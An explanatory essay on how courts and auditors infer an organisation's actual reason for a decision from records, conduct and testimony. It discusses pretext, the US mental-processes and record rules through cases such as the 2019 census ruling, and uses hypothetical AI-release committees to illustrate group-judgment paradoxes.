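# Inferring the Reasons for a Decision from Records Rather than Testimony

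## What counts as the reason for a decision?

Courts, auditors and investigators often have to establish why an organisation made a decision, usually when it has given one reason and an outsider suspects another. For example, a village refuses to let a developer build housing and cites its zoning plan, while the developer suspects hostility to the likely tenants. An artificial intelligence (AI) company releases a model and cites its safety tests, while a critic suspects that it was racing a competitor. The outsider can question the people involved or examine their documents and actions. Lawyers and auditors disagree about which method deserves more trust, and US administrative law, which governs federal agencies, bars most questioning of officials about their thinking.

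The *stated reason* is the reason a decision-maker gives officially. The *actual reason* is the consideration that led to the decision. When the two differ, lawyers call the stated reason a *pretext*.

### Three questions about one reason

People who dispute a decision tend to confuse three questions: whether the stated reason is good enough to support the decision, whether it was the actual reason, and whether the organisation would have decided the same way without it.

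One US case shows how far the answers can differ. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His memo said that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts found the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained". He also found that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the matter back to the Department of Commerce without holding that asking about citizenship was unlawful.

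Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, thought the case should have ended once the Court found the explanation adequate. He warned that political opponents can easily make accusations of pretext. Justice Samuel Alito went further. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes him as denying that federal judges may ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Roberts answered that the law makes agencies explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise genuine justifications, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose. A practical argument also supports Roberts, since people use an organisation's reasons to predict what it will do next. If a company says it held back a model because of a failed safety test, when in fact it lacked the computing power to serve customers, anyone who believes the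 statement will expect the company to be cautious the next time a test fails, which it may not be.

Philosophers make the same distinction between reasons that favour an action and reasons for which someone acts. *Reasons for Action* (2016), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Showing that she had the health benefit in mind would not prove that she acted on it, since a person can recognise two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, a point the entry traces to Donald Davidson. Similarly, neither a favourable safety report on a manager's desk nor a bonus tied to the launch date proves her reason for approving a launch.

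A bad reason can still be the actual reason for a decision rather than a pretext. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Similarly, if an organisation releases a product because of a botched test and cites that test, its stated reason is the actual one, even though it does not justify the release.

One can ask whether a decision would have been the same without the stated reason, or without the suspected one, but either question is about events that never happened. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for townhouses to be rented to low- and moderate-income tenants. The non-profit developer sued, alleging racial discrimination. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that if plaintiffs prove that a discriminatory purpose partly motivated the decision,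 the village must show that it would have decided the same way without that purpose. If it succeeds, the court lets the decision stand. The plaintiffs in Arlington Heights failed to prove a discriminatory purpose, so the burden never shifted to the village.

Even if a decision would have been the same without a suspected reason, that reason may still have played a part. For example, a board may have two reasons for refusing, each sufficient on its own, and act on both. It would still have refused if it had lacked one of them.

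Mixed motives of this kind are normal. Powell observed that a legislature or administrative body rarely acts from a single concern, and that one can rarely pick out a dominant purpose. An unstated extra motive therefore does not make the stated reason a pretext. In the census case, the Supreme Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because it might also have had others. It is less clear how much the stated reason must have contributed to the decision. Roberts wrote that the Voting Rights Act had "played an insignificant role" in the process, while Thomas took the majority to mean that it had played none.

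How much these questions matter depends on who is asking. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. It may set the decision aside or send it back, but it does not make the decision itself. In an audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence, compares what the organisation has done or claimed with a set standard, and reports to people who will rely on the result.

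### Testimony, records and conduct

Testimony is what people say when asked about the decision, such as live evidence in court, a sworn declaration, or an interview with an auditor. Records are what the organisation produced in the course of its work, such as the formal statement of reasons, minutes of meetings, emails, and computer logs. A memo that an official writes after a lawsuit has begun is not a record in this sense. It has the weaknesses of testimony because its author already knows what the dispute is about.

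American courts treat such memos with suspicion. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) concerned the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme that shields from deportation some people who came to the United States as children. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the government asked the Supreme Court to consider a later memo by Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen alongside the original one. The Court declined and treated the later memo as a *post hoc rationalisation*, a justification given after the decision, usually once somebody has challenged it. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reads the ruling as leaving an agency some room to elaborate on its first explanation but requiring it to start again if it wants new justifications.

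A post hoc rationalisation is offered after the decision, whereas a pretext misstates the reason for it, and a statement can be one without being the other. Ross issued his memo with his decision, and the Court still found the reason in it contrived. An official who writes down her reasons a year late may describe exactly what she thought at the time.

An outsider can also infer a reason from conduct, by comparing how likely the organisation would have been to act as it did if the stated reason were the actual one with how likely if it were not. In *Arlington Heights*, Powell listed the timing and sequence of events among the things to examine. He wrote that the case would have been far different if the village had always zoned the land for multiple-family housing and changed the classification when it learned of an integrated project. Departures from normal procedure may also be evidence,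 as may a decision that goes against the factors the decision-maker usually treats as important, when those factors strongly favour the opposite decision. Powell cited a case from Lawton, Oklahoma, in which the city refused to rezone a former school site for high-density housing. All the surrounding land already had that classification, and the city's present and former planning directors both testified that there was no zoning reason to refuse.

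By these measures, Arlington Heights had acted much as one would expect if its stated reason were the real one. The land around the site had been zoned single-family since 1959. The village's policy of using multiple-family zoning mainly as a buffer between houses and commercial or industrial land dated from 1962, long before the developer appeared. The planning commission even scheduled two extra hearings, partly for the developer's benefit. However, nobody had asked the Village Planner, the official chiefly responsible for zoning, for his opinion. Powell called the omission curious but drew no conclusion from it, because the plaintiffs had not proved what role the planner usually played. Without knowing that, an outsider cannot tell whether leaving him out was a departure from normal practice.

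In the census case, the sequence of events counted against Ross. He began taking steps to restore the citizenship question about a week into his tenure, and nothing from that period connected the project with voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. After the department sent its request, it declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting its need.

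Roberts found no single step improper, but together the steps fitted badly with Ross's account of a routine request from another department. Ross's conduct gave the trial judge grounds to reject his stated reason, but not enough to identify the actual one. The judge concluded that Ross had acted for unknown reasons unrelated to the Voting Rights Act.

### When the decision-maker is a group

Ross made his decision alone, so finding its actual reason meant finding his reason. But seven people voted on the Arlington Heights rezoning. When a group makes a decision, asking each member why and adding up the answers can fail to identify the group's reason, even if every member answers truthfully.

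Suppose three reviewers at an AI company decide by majority whether to release a model. They agree to release it only if (P) it tests below a danger threshold and (Q) its safeguards are sufficient. A reviewer who thinks both conditions are met votes for release.

| | P: below the danger threshold? | Q: safeguards suffice? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
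| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but if the committee takes the majority view on every question, it holds both that the model meets the two conditions and that the company should withhold it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's behaviour breached it, though only one judge finds both. The inconsistency arises because different people make up the two majorities, and on the committee only A belongs to both.

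Suppose an outsider asks the reviewers why the company withheld the model. B says that the safeguards were too weak, and C says that the model was too dangerous. Both are telling the truth, but the committee rejected each of their reasons by two votes to one. The most that anyone can accurately say about the committee is that a majority thought the model had failed at least one condition, with no majority agreeing on which one. Yet each objection was necessary to the outcome, because the vote would have gone two to one for release if either B had been satisfied about the safeguards or C about the danger.

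Even a unanimous vote can conflict with the majority's views on the reasons for it. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee answers "no" to a different question, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority answers "yes" to each question.

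The voting procedure also matters. Suppose the chair of the release committee takes separate votes on P and Q and lets the results determine whether to release the model. The company then releases it, and a majority supports each of the stated reasons. An outsider who interviews the reviewers will find that two out of three thought the model should not be released, and may well wrongly suspect that the stated reasons were a pretext.

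Records can fail in the same way. If the minutes contain only the final vote, they give no reason. If a secretary then writes that the committee withheld the model because of weak safeguards, the company has a prompt, honest, official document that attributes to the committee a view most of its members rejected. Minutes that give the majority result on every question are even more dangerous, because they show a committee that declared both conditions met and still refused, which is the sort of substantive departure that Powell treated as a possible sign of a hidden motive. To see what happened, a reader needs a record of how each reviewer voted on each condition and the rule for combining the votes. The problem can also develop over months, when a group settles one condition in January and another in June, then takes up the conclusion in September.

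A cleverer voting rule will not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for turning individual judgments into collective ones can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- It gives no member special weight.
- It settles each proposition by looking only at members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
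- Its results are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

Groups manage in practice by giving up one of these conditions, and which one they give up determines where the reason for the decision lies. If one executive has the final say, the question is again about a single person's reason. If the group votes on the premises and deduces the outcome, its reasons are the majority findings on those premises, whatever the members think of the result. A group can also require a large enough supermajority. For the three propositions in the release example, that means more than two-thirds, so all three reviewers would have to agree, and this committee would have no collective view on danger, safeguards or release.

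The proof shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't estimate how often. It also treats each judgment as acceptance or rejection, ignoring degrees of confidence. In practice, members who talk to one another may converge. List and Pettit describe one form of agreement that is enough to avoid the problem. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, the majority's judgments are the same as those of the person in the middle.

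## Why do US courts decline to question officials about their thinking?

Under the *mental-processes rule*, people who challenge a US agency's decision may not ordinarily question its officials about how they reached it. The Supreme Court developed the idea for juries and judges, extended it to tax assessors, and then applied it to a cabinet secretary. A related doctrine, the *record rule*, limits the reviewing court to the *administrative record*, the materials before the agency when it decided. Challengers therefore depend on documents collected by the agency they are suing.

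### From jurors to a cabinet secretary

In *Mattox v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court allowed jurors to testify that an outside influence had reached them, but not to say how far it had affected their minds. Other jurors could confirm or deny an event they had all witnessed, but only the juror himself could speak about his motives. The Court excluded testimony about motives whether it would have undermined or supported the verdict.

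The Supreme Court's *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904) applied similar reasoning to judges. Daniel Fayerweather had left a fortune to colleges, and relatives who lost a fight over the estate in New York's courts tried again in federal court. They argued that New York had taken their property without due process because its courts had never decided whether releases the relatives had signed were valid. Six years after his case had ended, the New York trial judge testified about what he had considered. The Court refused to use his testimony, reasoning that people rely on judgments and that a judge's later account of what he had in mind should not overturn one.

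Three years later, the Supreme Court extended the protection to officials who were neither jurors nor judges, in *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railway Company v. Babcock* (1907). Two railroads had tried to block Nebraska's taxes on their property. They alleged that the state's assessment board, frightened by political clamour, had decided in advance to add about $19 million to the valuation of railroad property and had then pretended to calculate the valuation. The railroads' lawyers cross-examined the board's members, including the Governor, about how they had arrived at the figures, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called "wholly improper".

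Holmes thought that cross-examination would expose confusion in the members' minds and let a losing party reopen a judgment intended to be final even if mistaken. The board also kept a record, which he considered the best evidence of what it had decided. If the railroads had wanted a ruling on a particular deduction, they could have asked for one and had the board's answer or refusal recorded. He added that people make charges of fraud easily, and often without appreciating the responsibility involved. Confusion among board members need not mean dishonesty, since assessors can agree on a figure without agreeing on how to reach it, just as the release committee's members had different objections to the same model.

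The phrase "mental processes" was already in use. In *Cleveland St Ry Co v. Backus*, an earlier dispute over railroad taxes in Indiana, a lawyer asked a member of the tax board whether he had considered the market value of any stocks. The trial court excluded the question as an attempt to inquire into the members' mental processes. Yet the lawyer had asked only what the member considered, a narrower question than why he decided as he did.

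In the Morgan litigation, the Supreme Court at first treated that narrower question as a proper one. In 1930 the Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that commission firms charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. In June 1933 a new Secretary, Henry Wallace, set maximum rates, and the firms brought fifty suits. They alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew of the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court restored them in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Congress had required a full hearing, and the Court held that the officer who decides "must consider and appraise the evidence" that justifies his findings.

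Wallace then answered written questions and testified. The transcript was about 10,000 pages long, with over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits, and the department had gathered all of it before he took office. He said he had dipped into the record to get the gist, read the firms' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the case with the department's Solicitor and officials of its Bureau of Animal Industry. The bureau had drafted 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

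In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough. It agreed with the government that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. But it struck down his order because the hearing had been unfair. The bureau had prosecuted the case against the firms and then written the findings, and the firms saw no concrete statement of the government's claims until the order arrived.

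Some of this had come out through the kind of testimony that the Court was now discouraging. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Supreme Court cited "the Secretary's frank disclosure" as showing that he had adopted the bureau's findings instead of making his own from the evidence. Most of the legally important facts that came out when Wallace was questioned concerned what people had done, such as who drafted the findings and who saw them, and his assistants could confirm or contradict him. These facts resemble the events that *Mattox* allowed jurors to describe.

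The trial court still held the disputed fees after the 1938 ruling. Wallace reopened the proceedings and set rates for the same period at the original level. The firms asked him to step aside for bias because he had written to a newspaper criticising the Court's decision, which he mistakenly believed meant returning the money to them. When they sued again, the trial court let them take his deposition and question him at trial about how he had studied the record, how much of it he had studied, and his consultations with subordinates.

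In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court called both steps improper. Justice Felix Frankfurter, citing *Fayerweather*, compared Wallace to a judge, whom nobody could subject to such scrutiny. He wrote that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. The Court also held that Wallace could decide the case even though he had publicly expressed strong views about it.

In 1941 the Court condemned questions much like those its 1936 ruling had made necessary. An official must still consider the evidence, but a challenger usually has to show, without questioning the official, that he failed to do so.

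### Holding an agency to its stated reason

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) settled that when a court cannot ask officials why they acted, it should review the reasons the agency gave at the time. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. The SEC relied on court decisions about managers' duties to shareholders, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers offered a different justification, based on the commission's experience of reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on grounds that the SEC itself had not relied on, and sent the case back. The SEC reached the same result, this time for reasons drawn from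 its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

*Chenery* limits judges as well as agencies. The Natural Resources Defense Council's brief in the census case quotes the opinion's warning against courts that "intrude upon the domain" Congress gave to an agency. If judges could supply their own justification for an agency's decision, they would be making the decision in the agency's place.

The *Chenery* principle ties an agency to its stated reason, whether or not that was the actual reason. Officials therefore comply with it if they invent a sound justification before they announce a decision, but they may lose in court if they acted for a good reason and wrote down a poor one.

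Sometimes an agency gives no reason for its decision. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved a six-lane interstate highway through Overton Park, a 342-acre public park in Memphis. The highway would destroy 26 acres of the park and cut its zoo off from the rest. Congress had forbidden the department to fund a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and Volpe did not explain why he thought that none did. When residents sued, the government filed affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had made the decision and that the evidence supported it. The lower courts refused to let the residents question a former Federal Highway Administrator who had taken part in the decision, and ruled for the government on the affidavits.

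The Supreme Court reversed in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). It dismissed the affidavits as post hoc rationalisations and told the trial court to review the full administrative record that was before Volpe. Hurst identifies this as the Court's first explicit statement of the record rule in *The Scope of Evidentiary Review in Constitutional Challenges to Agency Action* (2021). The Court also said that the trial judge could require the officials involved to testify, because papers alone might not show which factors Volpe had weighed.

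The Court described two situations in which officials might properly be questioned about their thinking. If they had made no formal findings at the time, questioning them might be the only way to review the decision. If they had made findings, the challenger would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Volpe could also still write findings, though the judge would have to read them critically because they would come after the decision.

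Judge Laurence Silberman wrote in *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum Served on the Office of the Comptroller* (1998) that where there are no findings, a challenger may inquire into the decision-making process to create a record, but that this does not necessarily allow questions about motive.

The trial judge in Memphis heard evidence for several weeks and concluded that Volpe had either not made the determination the statute required or had applied the wrong test. He returned the matter to Volpe, who announced in January 1973 that he could not find that the park route had no feasible and prudent alternative. The interstate never crossed the park. One case cannot show how often questioning officials changes a result, but here, when Volpe had to explain his decision, he did not repeat it, even though the government's affidavits had supported it.

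The Court soon made it easier for agencies to avoid such questioning. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had refused to allow a new bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, saying briefly that the town did not need another one. A court of appeals found the explanation inadequate and ordered a fresh trial of the facts. The Supreme Court disagreed because the explanation, though curt, gave the reason for the decision. A judge who needed more explanation could obtain affidavits or testimony from the agency, but still had to assess the reason against the administrative record "already in existence". If the record did not support the reason, the judge should send the decision back to the agency.

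An agency can therefore block the easier route to testimony by writing a short statement of reasons when it decides. This encourages officials to explain their decisions promptly, which helps anyone who later reads the file. But the people best placed to question an explanation must then show bad faith before they can obtain testimony.

### How a review works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. When someone sues under the APA, the agency's staff and lawyers first compile the record. If the agency held a formal, trial-like hearing, they mostly need to collect the transcript, exhibits and filings. Most agency decisions are informal, however. The APA requires courts to review "the whole record" but does not define what that includes for an informal decision.

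The record an agency gives a court can be thin. When the government ended DACA, which protected about 800,000 people, its record consisted of 256 pages from fourteen publicly available documents (Alter 2020, *A Record of What?*). Alter describes an older approach in which courts expected the record to contain mainly outside submissions that the decision-maker had personally considered. Some district courts have since demanded the internal emails, drafts, memos and meeting notes that informed a decision, including those that only subordinates saw. Alter favours this broader approach because he thinks judges need such material to tell whether the agency reasoned its way to the decision.

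Judges start from the *presumption of regularity*, which holds that officials did their duty properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Hurst notes that the Supreme Court first stated the presumption explicitly in 1926 and has often repeated it without much explanation. Under this presumption, a court accepts an agency's account of which materials the agency had before it until a challenger shows that the account is wrong.

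The agency may also withhold documents under the *deliberative-process privilege*, which protects internal opinions, recommendations and discussions that precede a decision. The privilege does not cover purely factual material. If a scientist's memo reports test results and then recommends approval, the agency may have grounds to withhold the recommendation but not the results. Some judges require a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it.

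A challenger who thinks something is missing from the record can ask the court to complete or supplement it, and the Natural Resources Defense Council stresses that these are different requests. Completing the record means adding material that was before the agency but was left out. Supplementing it means adding material that was not before the agency, which judges permit only in narrow circumstances, for example to explain a technical subject, to discover whether the agency ignored a relevant factor, or to investigate bad faith. A court grants *extra-record discovery* when it orders the agency to hand over documents from outside the record or provide witnesses. The record rule does not govern certain side questions, such as whether the decision harmed the challenger enough to give her a right to sue.

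Someone who suspects that a highway department ignored a report in its own files should ask to complete the record. If she wants to add a new traffic study that she commissioned, she is asking to supplement the record. The judge will probably refuse, because admitting the study would mean making the decision again with evidence the department never had.

Once the record is settled, the court compares the agency's explanation with it. The judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors, dealt with contrary evidence and gave a reason that supports its choice. If it did, the decision stands, even if they would have chosen differently. Otherwise, they normally return the matter to the agency and may cancel the decision in the meantime. As in the DACA case, the agency can then elaborate on its original reason or start again with a new one. It can give a new reason even if its first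 was a pretext.

### May an agency leave out its internal debate?

The Ninth Circuit's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024) involved this sort of record. The Forest Service wanted to log around Walton Lake, a 218-acre recreation site in Oregon, and replace trees infested with root rot and bark beetles. It approved the project in 2015, hired a logging company in 2016, and withdrew the approval after a judge halted the work. It approved and withdrew the project again in 2017. The 2016 contract was still in place when the agency approved the project a third time in 2020, and an environmental group argued that the contract had improperly limited the agency's choice. The group asked for a log of the agency's deliberative documents and for over 2,000 pages from the record of the earlier lawsuit, which it said had been before the agency all along.

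The court refused both requests. It presumed that the Service had compiled its record properly. It also reasoned that judges assess a decision by the agency's stated reasons, to which internal deliberations are ordinarily irrelevant. Deliberative documents are therefore not part of the record, so an agency need not list them. The court was following the District of Columbia Circuit, which took the same view in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019).

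On the 2,000 pages, the judges said that they placed "a thumb on the scale against supplementation". By the distinction above, the group was asking to complete the record rather than supplement it, since it claimed that the agency already had the pages. The difference matters because courts are much warier of evidence that the agency never saw. On the facts, the Service could answer that it had begun a new analysis in 2019 and relied on a new forest health report instead of the one from 2015.

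The judges allowed courts to order a log in some cases. The first version of their opinion, from July 2023, mentioned only bad faith or improper behaviour as a possible ground. In April 2024 they added that courts may review whether documents really are deliberative and may order a log "in appropriate circumstances", which they left for later cases to define.

The group did have some internal emails, including one in which an employee suggested that ending the logging contract would cost the Service money and prevent it from funding another project. A colleague in the same exchange explained that any work under the contract would have to follow the new decision, and that the Service might need to terminate it. The court preferred the formal environmental analysis, which compared four alternatives, to "selective quotations from email trails". That was reasonable here because the emails contained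 evidence for both sides, though a reader would need the whole exchange to see that.

When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Marsha Berzon and three colleagues objected. She wrote that the ruling lets agencies "sanitize the record". She pointed out that *Morgan* and *Overton Park* concerned testimony from officials after they had decided, which could not have been before the agency at the time, while deliberative documents could have been. On her account, the court had used a rule against questioning people to exclude contemporaneous documents, which judges need most when they cannot question anyone. Berzon also listed earlier Ninth Circuit cases that had relied on drafts, internal emails and even draft talking points.

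Berzon knew of no appeals court outside the District of Columbia that had taken this approach before. She cited a Tenth Circuit ruling that an agency may not unilaterally determine what the record contains. A related dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2017, after a trial judge ordered the government to complete its DACA record and provide a log. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, warned that judicial review "cannot function" if the agency alone chooses the documents. The Court then unanimously told the trial judge to resolve other threshold issues first, then consider whether he needed narrower additions to the record. Berzon reads this as confirming that judges may order logs. The Court did not decide whether deliberative documents belong in the record.

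### Who should choose the evidence?

Courts give several reasons for being reluctant to question officials, and some are stronger reasons than others for letting an agency select the documents.

Frankfurter's reason was respect between branches of government. Hurst adds that agencies often decide technical matters in which judges have no special expertise. Both are good reasons not to cross-examine a Secretary about whether he read all of a long transcript. But a judge can defer to the Forest Service about root rot without trusting it to choose which documents she sees. Berzon makes a similar point about the presumption of regularity. A court can presume that officials did their duty, but it must first decide what the duty was. If the law requires officials to produce everything that was before the agency, the court may presume that they did so, but the presumption does not establish that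 they were entitled to leave out internal advice.

The comparison with judges also has limits. In a lawsuit, each side puts evidence into the record and can see what the other has filed. The Nebraska railroads could ask the assessment board to record a ruling. In an informal decision, an outsider may not know which documents exist, so Holmes's confidence in the record as the best evidence is harder to justify.

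A second concern is that officials who expect opponents to read their advice may be less candid or stop writing it down, which would make the record worse. This is the most serious objection to demands for internal documents, though the judges in *Blue Mountains* did not test its prediction about how officials behave. It is a weaker reason to withhold a log, which can identify a memo without disclosing the advice in it. Agencies already have to justify claims of privilege when members of the public request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Berzon saw no reason why someone suing over a decision should learn less about the file than someone who merely asks for it.

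The burden on officials is a strong argument against depositions. Agencies make many contested decisions, and their heads could spend much of their time explaining them to lawyers. Hurst warns that wide-ranging discovery could let activist groups obstruct routine regulation. Logs of withheld documents are also burdensome, but Berzon describes a Nevada case in which an error came to light only because the judge ordered one. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that anything its staff had not put in the case file was deliberative, and it excluded between six and eight thousand emails without checking them individually. A record can be incomplete in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Refusing logs may also move the burden elsewhere, since challengers can file information requests and fight over those before they sue.

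The last argument, which Silberman put most plainly, is that officials' private motives are irrelevant in an ordinary challenge because the court judges whether the agency acted reasonably by looking at its stated reasons. He is right if the only issue is whether the stated reason is good enough. But the court still needs the facts and analysis that count against the decision, because an explanation that ignores a contrary report can look adequate to a court that hasn't seen the report.

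The argument fails when the issue is whether the stated reason was the actual one. Silberman himself held that the privilege does not apply when a claim is directed at the government's motive. But in an ordinary case, a challenger who alleges pretext must start with the record the agency compiled, and must usually make a strong showing of bad faith before a court will order discovery beyond it. Berzon observed that if the agency has left out its internal deliberations and need not list them, the challenger can rely only on public statements and leaks. Courts need some threshold, since accusations of bad faith are as easy to make now as when Holmes complained about them. Requiring a log of the omitted documents would keep the current threshold while giving the challenger some idea of what to ask for.

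## When will a US court look behind the stated reason?

In the census case, the Supreme Court sent a decision back to an agency because the stated reason was a pretext. According to Justice Thomas, the Court had never done that before, and had never found a showing of bad faith strong enough to justify questioning officials. The case is therefore the best guide to what such a showing requires. A court will also look behind the stated reason if challengers can bring a claim that depends on motive, such as a claim that officials punished a critic for speaking, because it must then decide whether the forbidden reason played a part.

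### How the census documents reached the court

The trial court learned in stages what lay behind the Justice Department's request for a citizenship question.

| Date | Event | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Ross starts work on restoring the question about a week after taking office | A later memo by Ross, then internal emails |
| March 2017 | Ross sends Congress a required report on the subjects planned for the census, without mentioning citizenship | The report to Congress |
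| During 2017 | Ross's staff look for another department to request the data, and Ross contacts the Attorney General | Internal emails and other records |
| 12 December 2017 | The Department of Justice requests the question | The administrative record as first filed |
| 26 March 2018 | Ross announces his decision and cites the request | His decision memo |
| June 2018 | Ross writes that he had been considering the question since early 2017 | A supplemental memo |

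The administrative record that the government first filed in June 2018 included the December letter and several Census Bureau memos about the question's likely effects. A judge who saw only those papers would have had little reason to doubt that the Justice Department had first proposed the question. Soon after, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added the supplemental memo to provide "further background and context". In it he disclosed that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would support the question and, if so, request it, which meant that Ross had invited the request he gave as his reason.

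The challengers argued that the government must have left out documents from 2017. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, ordered the government to complete the record and, at the same hearing, allowed extra-record discovery. The two sides then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. In August and September 2018, Furman ordered depositions of Ross and the acting head of the Justice Department's civil rights division. The Supreme Court let the civil rights official's deposition go ahead but put Ross's on hold, and Ross never testified in the case. Furman held an eight-day trial that November.

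### What the documents proved

In *New York v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, Furman found that the completed administrative record was enough to prove pretext and that the other evidence merely confirmed it. Thomas's dissent quotes the facts from the record that Furman relied on. They included the sequence of events from Ross's early decision to his personal approach to the Attorney General, and conspicuous departures from normal procedure.

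All of these concern what people did and when, so Furman could establish them without asking Ross what he had been thinking. The depositions added some detail, including the policy director's remark about finding "the best rationale", but the documents already showed Ross's staff looking for a department willing to make the request.

Chief Justice Roberts reported Furman's view that the documents were sufficient to prove pretext, but he reviewed the finding in light of all the evidence, including the depositions. Thomas noted that the majority never claimed that the administrative record alone would prove pretext. The Supreme Court therefore left open whether a challenger can win on documents alone, though the documents could show most of the facts that Roberts stressed.

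Furman also found that officials had concealed from the Census Bureau how the Justice Department's letter originated, and that the Commerce Department had revised the Bureau's description of its process for adding questions. In his view, Ross and his aides had acted like people with something to hide, which suggested that they were hiding something. The majority did not rely on this argument. It is weaker than the argument from the sequence of events, because officials may conceal how a request came about only to avoid embarrassment, even when they believe in the reason for it.

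### "Premature" but "ultimately justified"

Roberts agreed with the government that Furman had allowed extra-record discovery too early. At that point, Furman knew that Ross had come to office inclined to add the question, that the Justice Department had shown no interest until Ross asked, that Ross had overruled his career staff, and that he had refused further testing of the question. Roberts thought those facts justified only an order to complete the record. In an earlier opinion in the same litigation, Justice Neil Gorsuch had seen nothing unusual in a new cabinet secretary acting as Ross had.

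But then the 12,000 pages provided much better evidence of bad faith. Roberts called Furman's order "premature" but "ultimately justified", because the pages largely justified the discovery that had taken place, which did not include Ross's deposition.

Thomas had a point when he objected that the majority never identified which of the new documents amounted to a strong showing of bad faith. The ruling is also hard for trial judges to apply, since they cannot know what later documents will reveal. Its more useful lesson is that a judge should first have the agency complete its record, then look there for signs of bad faith, and allow testimony only if she finds them.

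This procedure depends on the completed record including internal documents. In the census case, it did because the government agreed to include them and did not contest Furman's finding that the record was incomplete. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, the evidence available before that agreement was too weak to justify depositions. If the government had instead argued, as the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Blue Mountains*, that deliberative documents are not part of the record and need not be logged, the challengers might never have obtained the emails, which were the best evidence of bad faith.

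The supplemental memo also mattered more than its author likely intended, because without it the challengers would have had less reason to think that anything was missing. A court that relies on an agency to disclose the first sign of pretext will probably miss cases in which officials keep quiet.

Furman had cancelled Ross's decision and barred him from restoring the question until he corrected the legal errors. The Supreme Court disagreed with Furman about most of those errors, but upheld his decision to send the matter back because of the pretext. The government had conceded in the lower court that a finding of pretext would require this. Ross remained free to try again with a genuine reason, but the Census Bureau needed to finalise the questionnaire for printing by the end of June 2019. The Court ruled on 27 June, which left too little time, so the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

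### The dissenters' case

Roberts and Thomas agreed that unstated political considerations routinely influence agencies. Thomas argued that a pretext claim could therefore succeed, if at all, only when the stated reason "did not factor at all" into the decision. An administrative record will rarely contain proof that the stated reason played no part.

He offered an innocent explanation for most of the evidence. The approach to the Department of Homeland Security suggested to him only that the director of policy thought citizenship data would help with immigration and national security. The acting head of the civil rights division had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other lawyers there had reviewed it, including the chief of the section that enforces voting rights. The Justice Department had refused to meet the Census Bureau because the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out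 of its request. Ross had at first favoured a citizenship question alone, but he changed his mind after hearing the Bureau's advice and chose to combine the question with data from other agencies' files.

Some of these explanations are better than others. The legal review is evidence that the Justice Department took the request seriously, and the refusal to meet the Bureau proves little given the meeting's purpose. But the approach to Homeland Security supports Roberts's view at least as much as Thomas's. If the director was thinking about immigration, he was looking for a use for the data that had nothing to do with voting rights. Ross changed his mind about how to collect the data but still wanted to put the question to every household, so his flexibility is weak evidence of why he wanted it.

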